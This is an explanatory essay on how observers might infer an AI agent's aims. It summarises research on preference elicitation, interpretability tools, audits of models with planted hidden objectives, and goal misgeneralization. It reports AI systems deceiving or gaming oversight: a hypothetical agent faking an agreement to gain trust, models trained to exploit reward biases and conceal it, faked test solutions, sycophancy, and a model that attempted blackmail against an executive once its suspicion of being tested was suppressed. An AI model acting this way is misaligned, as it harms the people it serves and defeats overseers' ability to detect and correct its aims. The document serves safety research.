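3. An account that people would find reasonable contains much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account has to include such details, so it is longer.
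4. Reversing both the planner and the rewards turns the reasonable account into one in which the person wants the exact opposite. This adds almost nothing to the program's length.

An observer who prefers the shortest accounts will therefore prefer the wrong ones. The third step is a plausible conjecture, and the other steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching the person for longer could not help.

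People nevertheless judge each other's aims every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to fail. These beliefs don't come from observation alone. If a man touches a hot stove and screams, we assume he didn't mean to touch it. Such assumptions probably work well between humans because humans are alike, but nobody knows how well they would work for an unfamiliar mind.

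The choice among the three readings matters little for prediction, because all three predict the same behaviour. By Levin's definition, the man also has the same goal in every row of the table, since he always keeps the tomatoes watered. The choice does matter to someone who wants to help him, because a helper who believed the second account would pull up the tomatoes. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that learn human preferences in order to serve them. For humans who want to predict a larger mind, the greater danger is that two agents may behave alike now and differently later.

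### Two guardians of an oak wood

An artificial agent might take charge of a newly planted oak wood in 2030. It may be Keeper, which wants an old wood standing there in 2130, or Feller, which wants as much oak timber as possible in 2130 and will cut down every tree to get it. For the first ten years, both would act the same way, watering the saplings, keeping out the deer and buying the neighbouring field.

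A villager who doesn't know which agent the village has thinks there is a 70% chance that it is Keeper, so her odds are 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of what she saw if it is Keeper / probability of what she saw if it is Feller)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Both agents would behave identically, so each day's ratio is 1, and the combined ratio after 3,650 days of perfect records is also 1. Her odds are still 7 to 3, and she has learned nothing about what will happen to the trees in 2130.

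The example depends on Keeper and Feller behaving exactly alike. Suppose instead that each day's work is 0.1% more probable under Keeper's aim, and that each day is independent evidence. After ten years the likelihood ratio is 1.001^3,650, or about 38, and the probability that the agent is Keeper rises from 70% to about 99%. The behaviour of real agents with different aims would probably differ in some such way, but to use this evidence the villager would have to know how Keeper's work should differ from Feller's. If the agent is a much better forester than she is, she may not know what an expert who wanted timber would do differently.

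The problem is so bad because the agent plans so far ahead. An observer can learn a thermostat's set point within an hour, and an agent that wants something by Tuesday has to act by Tuesday. An agent whose aim lies a century away can spend decades on preparations that would serve many other aims equally well. Its aim can stay unclear during that time without any deception, although an agent that knew people were watching might also have a reason to hide behaviour that would distinguish its aim from the others.

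### Disturbing the system

Biologists face a similar problem when they watch a normal tadpole turn into a frog. Each part of the face might move a fixed distance in a fixed direction, or the parts might keep moving until they form a frog's face. Both accounts predict the same result for a normal tadpole, so watching more normal tadpoles wouldn't help biologists choose between them.

Experimenters therefore put the parts of tadpoles' faces in the wrong places. If each part moved a fixed distance, the frogs' faces should have been badly scrambled. Levin recounts that the eyes, jaws and other structures took unusual paths, stopped when they reached the right arrangement, and formed largely normal faces. In another experiment, a salamander's tail grafted onto its side slowly turned into a limb, which suits that part of the body better.

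In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin argues that for any system, neither what it is made of nor where it came from is a reliable guide to how much agency it has, so an observer has to find out by experiment.

A disturbance can distinguish Keeper from Feller only if they would respond to it differently during the test. If a storm killed a third of the saplings, both would replant them. The villager already knew that the agent wants living oaks for now, so she would learn nothing new, and the likelihood ratio would still be 1.

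She could instead ask the agent to sign a binding agreement never to fell the wood. Suppose Keeper would sign with 90% probability and Feller with 10%. If the agent signs, the ratio is 9, and the odds that it is Keeper rise to 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Or she could offer it a mature wood today. Keeper would protect the old trees, while Feller would have a reason to start cutting.

Neither test is as reliable for such an agent as moving an eye is for a tadpole, because a tadpole doesn't know that it is in an experiment. Feller might sign because it expected to get the agreement annulled by 2130, or spare one mature wood so that people would trust it with ten more. If it would sign as readily as Keeper, the ratio is 1 again. A test is informative only if Feller would lose more by the deception than it would gain, perhaps because the agreement can't be undone. But it is hard for humans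 to be sure that a far more capable agent couldn't undo it.

The villager can also test only the aims she has thought of. An agent that wanted nothing but the truffles under the oaks might sign as readily as Keeper, and its signature would strengthen her false belief that it was Keeper.

### What competence does reveal

An agent's success shows that it knows something about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. Planning uses a goal and a world model to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. Richens and colleagues instead use a policy and known goals to find the world model.

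Their theorem is about agents that accept goals from outside, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps it contains. The failure rate, δ, is how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, so with a δ of 0.1, its chance of reaching any goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can then estimate P with an error of at most

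√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals with 50 steps, and about 0.011 for one that can handle 5,000.

In this method, an observer has the agent choose between goals it can't achieve together. Suppose she wants to know how often a stiff door opens when pushed. She lets the agent commit either to the door opening at most 30 times in 100 pushes or to it opening more than 30 times. A competent agent will usually pick the more likely result. By changing the threshold and noting where the agent switches, she can work out roughly how often the door opens.

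Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem depends on agents having long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect at goals it can reach with its next action need not have learned anything about how the world works. Observers can therefore infer one thing about an agent with a large cone. If it reliably achieves many distant goals, it must have an accurate model of the world. The good regulator theorem, which Pezzulo and Levin cite for a similar claim, is weaker support. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the agent's policy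 is deterministic, and always doing the same thing would satisfy it.

The proof covers agents that can see the whole state of their environment, which no real-world agent can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of it. The original theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

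None of this reveals what the agent wants, because the observer supplies the goals. Keeper and Feller could have identical models of soil, weather and timber prices and still have different aims. Still, knowing what an agent knows helps in judging its aims. If it floods a village, we would infer very different aims depending on whether it knew the dam would break.

### Whether language models have preferences to find

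Keeper and Feller each have one aim, which stays the same for a century. Existing AI systems may not have aims that stable. Researchers have looked for stable preferences in language models, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model pairs of outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always replied "A" would appear to have no preference.

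They then gave each outcome x a utility in the form of a bell curve, with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Their formula for the probability that a model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. When these curves predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are coherent in the sense that a single ranking, with some noise, explains them.

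The larger models had very coherent preferences. They rarely formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if a model decided every pair by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

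Some of the rankings were alarming. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Its choices between $1,000 now and other sums later fitted a hyperbolic discounting curve, as human choices often do. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But the longest delay tested was five years, so the results are little evidence about goals a century away.

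Critics attribute some of these results to the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of human lives with GPT-4o. The model's answers again ranked countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but consistently rated all lives equally on a five-point scale that included one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

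A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, since developers may have trained the models to avoid ranking nationalities. A mother who says she loves her children equally might still reach for one first in a fire. But the forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a firm ranking, so the exchange rates between lives are poor evidence of what GPT-4o would do.

Preferences have remained coherent in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. In the paper's experiments on behaviour, however, the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives. The LessWrong post *do llms have desires* points out that people show they value something by working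 for it, and that choosing between "A" and "B" requires no work. The post proposes telling a model that an outcome will happen if it does well on a task, then measuring how well it does.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes what models say they prefer from what they choose when they have reason to think the choice is real. It cites a study that found only moderate coherence between the two.

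*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a single ranking lies behind a model's answers. If one does, and the answers vary only through ordinary noise, a model that prefers x to y 80% of the time and y to z 70% of the time should prefer x to z at least 80% of the time. Models break this rule, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in choices about who should survive a road accident. The paper treats this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' approach.

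But the rule holds only if the noise is about equally large for every outcome, and Mazeika and colleagues allow it to vary. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only z varies widely, with a standard deviation of 10. Under their formula, the model will almost always prefer x to y but will prefer x to z only 58% of the time. A single noisy ranking can therefore break the rule too. The title's claim, that several rankings predict the choices better than one, is stronger evidence. A model might rank outcomes by the number of people saved in one context and by their ages in another, and an observer looking for a single aim would find an average that the model never acts on.

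These experiments show that language models answer questions about preferences consistently. A goal in Levin's sense also requires the system to act to bring something about, and the evidence that language models do this is much weaker.

### Whether errors come from a wrong aim

An agent that pursues the wrong aim should make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, while an agent without a stable aim should make different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. They split a system's error into two parts:

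error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, which is the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose one clock runs three minutes fast on average, with a variance of 1, and another runs one minute fast on average, with a variance of 9. Both have a total error of 10, but the first clock's error-incoherence is 0.1 and the second's is 0.9.

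Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which let them compare models of different sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Across these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Models think longer about harder questions, which might explain this, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were more incoherent.

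The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

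Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also reduced the incoherence by averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a science question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is rarely possible for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. But other ways of checking for mistakes might have a similar effect, and a more capable system might be better at them.

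*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A system that almost never erred would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post adds that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A reply from the researchers' side accepts some of this and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure.

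*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why a model's errors vary more when it reasons for longer. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The questions would then cause the extra variation, whatever the model's aims.

The results are good evidence that the errors of 2025 models often vary between attempts, but weaker evidence about the models' aims, because an agent can pursue one aim in many ways. A chess player who chooses her openings at random still wants to win every game. The measure also counts only departures from the answer the researchers wanted, so it can't detect an aim that leads to the right answers for now. During their first ten years, Keeper and Feller would both do everything the village asked, so there would be no errors to analyse.

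## Reading aims from inside a system

Keeper and Feller would look the same to the village for decades, but something inside them would have to differ. Feller, for example, has more reason to estimate how much timber the trees will yield in 2130. A biologist can record only some of the activity in an animal's brain, and nobody could record anything inside an alien that kept its distance. But the engineers who run an artificial agent can save every number it computes, run it again from the same starting point, and change one number to see what else changes. It is still hard to find the agent's aim among all those numbers.

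### What would count as finding a goal

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. To find a goal in the activations, a researcher needs a pattern that stands for some state of affairs, and evidence that this pattern leads the model to choose actions that bring that state about. For example, covering the thermometer on the case of an old thermostat doesn't affect the heating, but turning up the dial makes the room warmer, because only the dial holds the set point.

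Researchers often look for such patterns with a probe, a small program trained to read one kind of fact from activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes on an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. The probes revealed which squares the agent planned to step onto and where it planned to push the boxes. When the researchers added the pattern that meant "never step here" to the activations for certain squares, the agent's internal plan changed.

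Some patterns are easy to read from an agent's activations but hard to use to change its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers used probes to read the state of a grid from an agent's activations. They then replaced the activations in one layer with those from a grid where a different move was best. The agent's choice didn't change in any of 456 runs. The researchers suspect that the information is spread over many layers, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that an agent ignores a pattern.

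A successful intervention may reveal only an instrumental goal. If engineers weakened the pattern for "healthy oaks", Keeper and Feller would both neglect the saplings. The engineers would learn more by making the agent believe that a disease will ruin the trees' timber but leave them alive. Keeper would go on tending the trees, while Feller would want to replace them. The villager could tell the agent about such a disease, but it might not believe her. Engineers who knew where it stored its beliefs could change them directly.

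### Extracting a concept and testing it

A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to a single idea. A widely held explanation is that models represent more ideas than they have numbers, so the ideas overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Researchers use it as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, h.
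2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each h from a large dictionary of other lists, d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time. This gives h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where most of the a's are zero. Each d is called a feature.
3. For each feature, they collect the passages in which it is most active. A person or another language model looks for what the passages have in common and gives the feature a label.
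4. They check whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in new text.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding activations accurately, so its features need not mean anything to humans. The final check is also weak, because a label can predict a feature's activity without describing what the feature does. A feature labelled "forests" might respond to anything people want to protect, if most of the passages that activated it were about trees.

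An intervention is a stricter test. Šekrst and Geld describe one that Jack Lindsey and colleagues carried out in 2025 on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model:

1. The researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and a feature labelled "Texas" became active before it did so.
2. If the label was right, replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento".
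3. They suppressed the "Texas" feature, put in the one for California, and let the model finish.
4. It answered "Sacramento".

If the label had been wrong, the prediction would probably have failed. One weakness is that the features came from a substitute network that imitates the original model, though the answer came from the original. A bigger problem is that the analysis took a great deal of human effort for one question, and Šekrst and Geld note that commercial models have millions of features.

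### Searching for a planted objective

The Dallas researchers knew what to look for, but in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find an objective without being told what it was. They taught a language model that the programs scoring its answers have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide this. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective. The study compared "black-box" access, which lets investigators only feed text to a model and read its output, with "white-box" access to its internals.

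*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Two of the study's techniques didn't require access to the model's internals. Investigators could ask the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or have it continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format. A model that has learned to conceal information as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

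Four teams and one model are a small sample, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models by planting one of 14 hidden behaviours in each, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and training the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with a model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. The investigator then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

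| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper program writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper program sets up chats in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper program chooses the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the white-box tools did as well as the best black-box tools. Trying to make models more honest hurt the investigation, because the models often reported faults they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they did help with models that had a hidden bias against AI regulation, planted by the easier of two methods. There they raised the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, while two of the black-box tools raised them to 15.

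The investigator often had useful evidence but couldn't turn it into the right guess. One model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features about the format of such problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. The villager had the same problem with the agent that wanted only truffles. A more capable investigator might make better use of the tools.

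### Thoughts that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later. Its output is already in words, so nobody has to label features.

The researchers change the activations at one layer very slightly and calculate how much the activations at the final layer change. They do this for 1,000 passages and average the results, because the effect in a single passage depends on what that passage is about. The average is a table of numbers, J. Every language model already has another table, W, that turns its final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens combines them:

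word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words roughly describe h. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", "spider" scored highly in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model was using the idea of a spider, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the activation alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

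The lens can also reveal plans. Sonnet 4.5 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and "fight" appeared in the lens before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced the wording that led up to it. This plan is a goal in Levin's sense, with a cone that spans only one line of verse.

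Gurnee and colleagues then used the lens on the model with the planted objective. They gave it ordinary requests, such as multiplying 17 by 23 or giving a banana bread recipe, and read the lens just as it began to answer. "Reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective.

This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which two words to look for. They also acknowledge that a list of words doesn't show how the ideas fit together. If the lens showed "oak", "timber" and "2130", the agent might be planning either to sell the timber or to stop others from taking it.

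An agent may behave differently when it suspects a test, and the lens can help with this problem too. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. The lens showed words such as "leverage", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for words that marked the situation as artificial, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its earlier good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

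### What the lens leaves unread

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that Anthropic's models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so, so developers can't rely on written reasoning alone. The lens detects some of these unspoken thoughts, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the patterns it reads account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

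That small share has a large effect on some tasks. The researchers split the pattern for each concept into the part that the lens could read, typically 6–7% of the total, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something and name it, then swapped in either the readable part or the rest of a different item's pattern. Swapping in the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest.

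Other tasks hardly use the readable part. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues infer that well-practised processes can bypass the patterns the lens reads, and they warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass them after enough training. An aim that had shaped an agent's choices for years might therefore be harder to read than a plan it had just made.

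The lens also has entries only for words and parts of words in the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as two separate words. An idea with no name might be scattered across many unrelated words or not appear at all. Some of the lens's output already makes no sense to the researchers, and they don't know whether it is noise or something they can't recognise.

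### Aims that nobody planted

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that a planted objective can be easy to find. The researchers trained models to promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse, to defend the idea that planets move on epicycles, or to slip in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then looked for features that were more active when a model pursued its objective than when it did something else. The right feature ranked first in all six sets of tests, and the passages that activated it explicitly named the objective.

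The researchers could make that comparison because they knew when each objective would show itself. They would not know this about an aim that arose by accident during training, and they might not have an earlier version of the model without it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model, whereas an unplanned aim might be spread much more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether tools that find implanted behaviours would work as well on natural ones.

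If the aim involved a concept that humans lack, the labels would probably be misleading. Some flowers that look plain yellow to us have ultraviolet markings that bees can see. If a feature responded to those markings, a person naming it from ordinary photographs might call it "yellow flowers". That label would work until the feature responded to a white flower with the same markings. A language model that learned its concepts from human writing might well choose the same label.

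Engineers can still intervene on a feature they don't understand. They could remove it, see which of the agent's choices changed, and learn that something in the feature mattered to the agent. Grandmasters similarly learned some of AlphaZero's unnamed ideas from examples, but they already knew that AlphaZero was trying to win.

### Translation by stronger systems

If humans can't read a larger mind, another AI system might do it for them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that proposes a label for a feature, designs experiments to test it, and revises the label when the results don't fit. Its developers expect it to improve as language models do. Software could examine millions of features, which would solve much of the problem of scale.

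Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and translate whole activations into English. They call their system a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study:

1. The translator receives an activation, h, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce h again.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

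They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the translations led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that it had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. AI investigators using the translator, but without access to the training data, also found the root cause of the behaviour that Marks and colleagues had planted.

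But the translations contain invented details. A passage about a historical dynasty might produce a translation that names a king the passage never mentions. People can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but they have nothing similar to check against when a translation describes what the model intends.

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction doesn't make a translation true, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. In their example, a translation describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the part about the words to rebuild the activation. If so, the score would stay the same even if the claim about softening bad news were false or left out.

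Because the two copies learn together, they might develop a private code. The translator could use the word "meanwhile" for anything to do with deception, and the reconstructor could still rebuild the activation, but a human reader wouldn't know that the word referred to deception. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for such codes by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that didn't train with the translator. If the score falls sharply, the original pair probably used a private code. Passing this test would show that other systems can use a description to rebuild the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

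A better check is to use the translation to predict something humans can observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a poem in which Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme on "rabbit". They rewrote the translation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. Šekrst and Geld note, however, that such an edit might work like an extra instruction in the prompt, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the original state was a belief or a plan.

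This kind of check doesn't require humans to be as capable as the translator. They may be unable to discover an agent's aim themselves, but they can test a proposed answer by predicting what the agent would do if it were true. If a translator reported that the village's agent wanted timber, engineers could copy the agent, make the copy believe it was 2130, and see whether it tried to cut down trees. They could also plant known aims in other agents and count how many the translator found.

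Both checks become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable. A translator that identifies every planted aim may still fail on an aim of a different kind. If it has aims of its own, it might translate honestly only when it expects humans to know the answer. The copy might realise that it isn't really 2130. Gurnee and colleagues could suppress such suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 because it appeared as words such as "fake", but a larger mind might not represent its doubts in words humans recognise.

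## Predicting aims from how an agent was made

The villagers could also ask who built the agent that looks after their oaks, and what its makers built it to do. The makers may have wanted an old wood or a supply of timber, and they may be willing to say which. If so, the villagers could learn more about its aims by asking them than by studying how it works.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will seek:

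1. **Competent design.** If its designers can make it stably pursue a goal they chose, it will pursue that goal.
2. **Inheritance.** If they create it directly from a human mind, it may keep some of that person's motives.
3. **Shared instrumental reasons.** Agents with very different final goals often need the same means, so an observer can predict some of what an agent will seek without knowing its final goal.

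Competent design and inheritance both let people infer an agent's aims from its origin. Bostrom thinks an origin can be informative even without a designer. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, as evolved creatures tend to. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, so people have to look at how it came about.

### Why training does not write in a goal

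An agent's design reveals its aim only if the designers succeeded in giving it the aim they chose. Deep Blue's programmers wrote down what counts as a win, and the program searched for moves that led to one. Nobody knows which numbers to set in a large neural network to give it a chosen aim, so developers train it instead.

In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that attempts a task many times, and each attempt earns a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The algorithm uses the reward, but the network need not represent it. Training selects for behaviour, so it does not favour one goal over another if both produce the right behaviour during training.

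Suppose developers train forestry agents in simulations that last ten years, and reward them for healthy oaks. Keeper and Feller would behave identically for those ten years and earn identical rewards, so the rewards would not favour Keeper. Which of them emerged would depend on something else, such as which goal the network could learn more easily.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure on purpose. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to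 the right-hand end.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found it in other games too. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

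In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the extra keys were useless, but the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, treating an instrumental goal as if it were a final one.

Langosco and colleagues separate these failures from incompetence by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. They ask how probable the path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward, and how probable if it were a device with no goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward but pursuit of a goal explains its path better.

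It can still be unclear which goal the agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been running to the right or to the tall wall at the end of each level, and only further tests favoured "right". One part of its network chose actions and another estimated future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the reward estimates could have been wrong about where it would run.

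More varied training made the agent go for the coin far more reliably, even when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Greater ability alone would not have the same effect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans toward the wrong goal, a better model of the world may only make it pursue that goal more competently.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing what training optimises. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible reward on that level minus the reward the policy earns. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 999 levels out of 1,000, and that an agent can always get wherever it is going. Then:

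| Policy | Average reward | Greatest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the right-hand end | 9.99 | 10 |

The usual training method, which maximises the average reward, barely distinguishes the two policies and may settle on whichever is easier to learn. Minimax-regret training, which minimises the greatest regret, strongly favours the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur under the usual method but not under minimax-regret training, if training succeeds. In its tests on small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the usual method but did not always find the right policy.

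Both remedies need training situations in which the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different results. If even a few of the forestry simulations ran until 2130, Feller would cut down the trees and lose its reward. But the simulated century would have to resemble the real one closely enough for what Feller learned to apply outside the simulation, and the developers would have to realise that they needed such long simulations.

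### Squirrels and sugar

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this problem to be much worse in a superintelligence. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement to their book, they argue that such a system would end up with aims that seem pointless and alien to us, and that pursuing them would cause human extinction as a side effect.

The ancestors of squirrels had to store food for the winter long before any of them had a brain that could understand winter. Those with a slight urge to bury nuts survived more often, so the urge spread. A squirrel that buries a nut is not trying to have descendants. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent.

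Humans like sugar for the same sort of reason. Sweet food was usually nourishing, and nourished people had more children, so evolution favored a taste for sweetness. Then people learned to make sweets, and now a person who eats only the tastiest food available damages their health. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's earlier writing, evolution produced rewards like this because the brain needs a reward that it can connect with the meal. The benefits of eating can come much later, as when fat eaten in autumn helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. In Levin's terms, a process that selected for results over generations produced desires that extend only to the next meal.

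Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI training likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour at the time. Their example is that language models tend to flatter people. Training data cannot clearly separate "do what helps the user" from "do what makes the user say it helped", because both usually earn the same approval. A system with more intelligence and more options would find more situations in which the two differ, as humans did with sugar.

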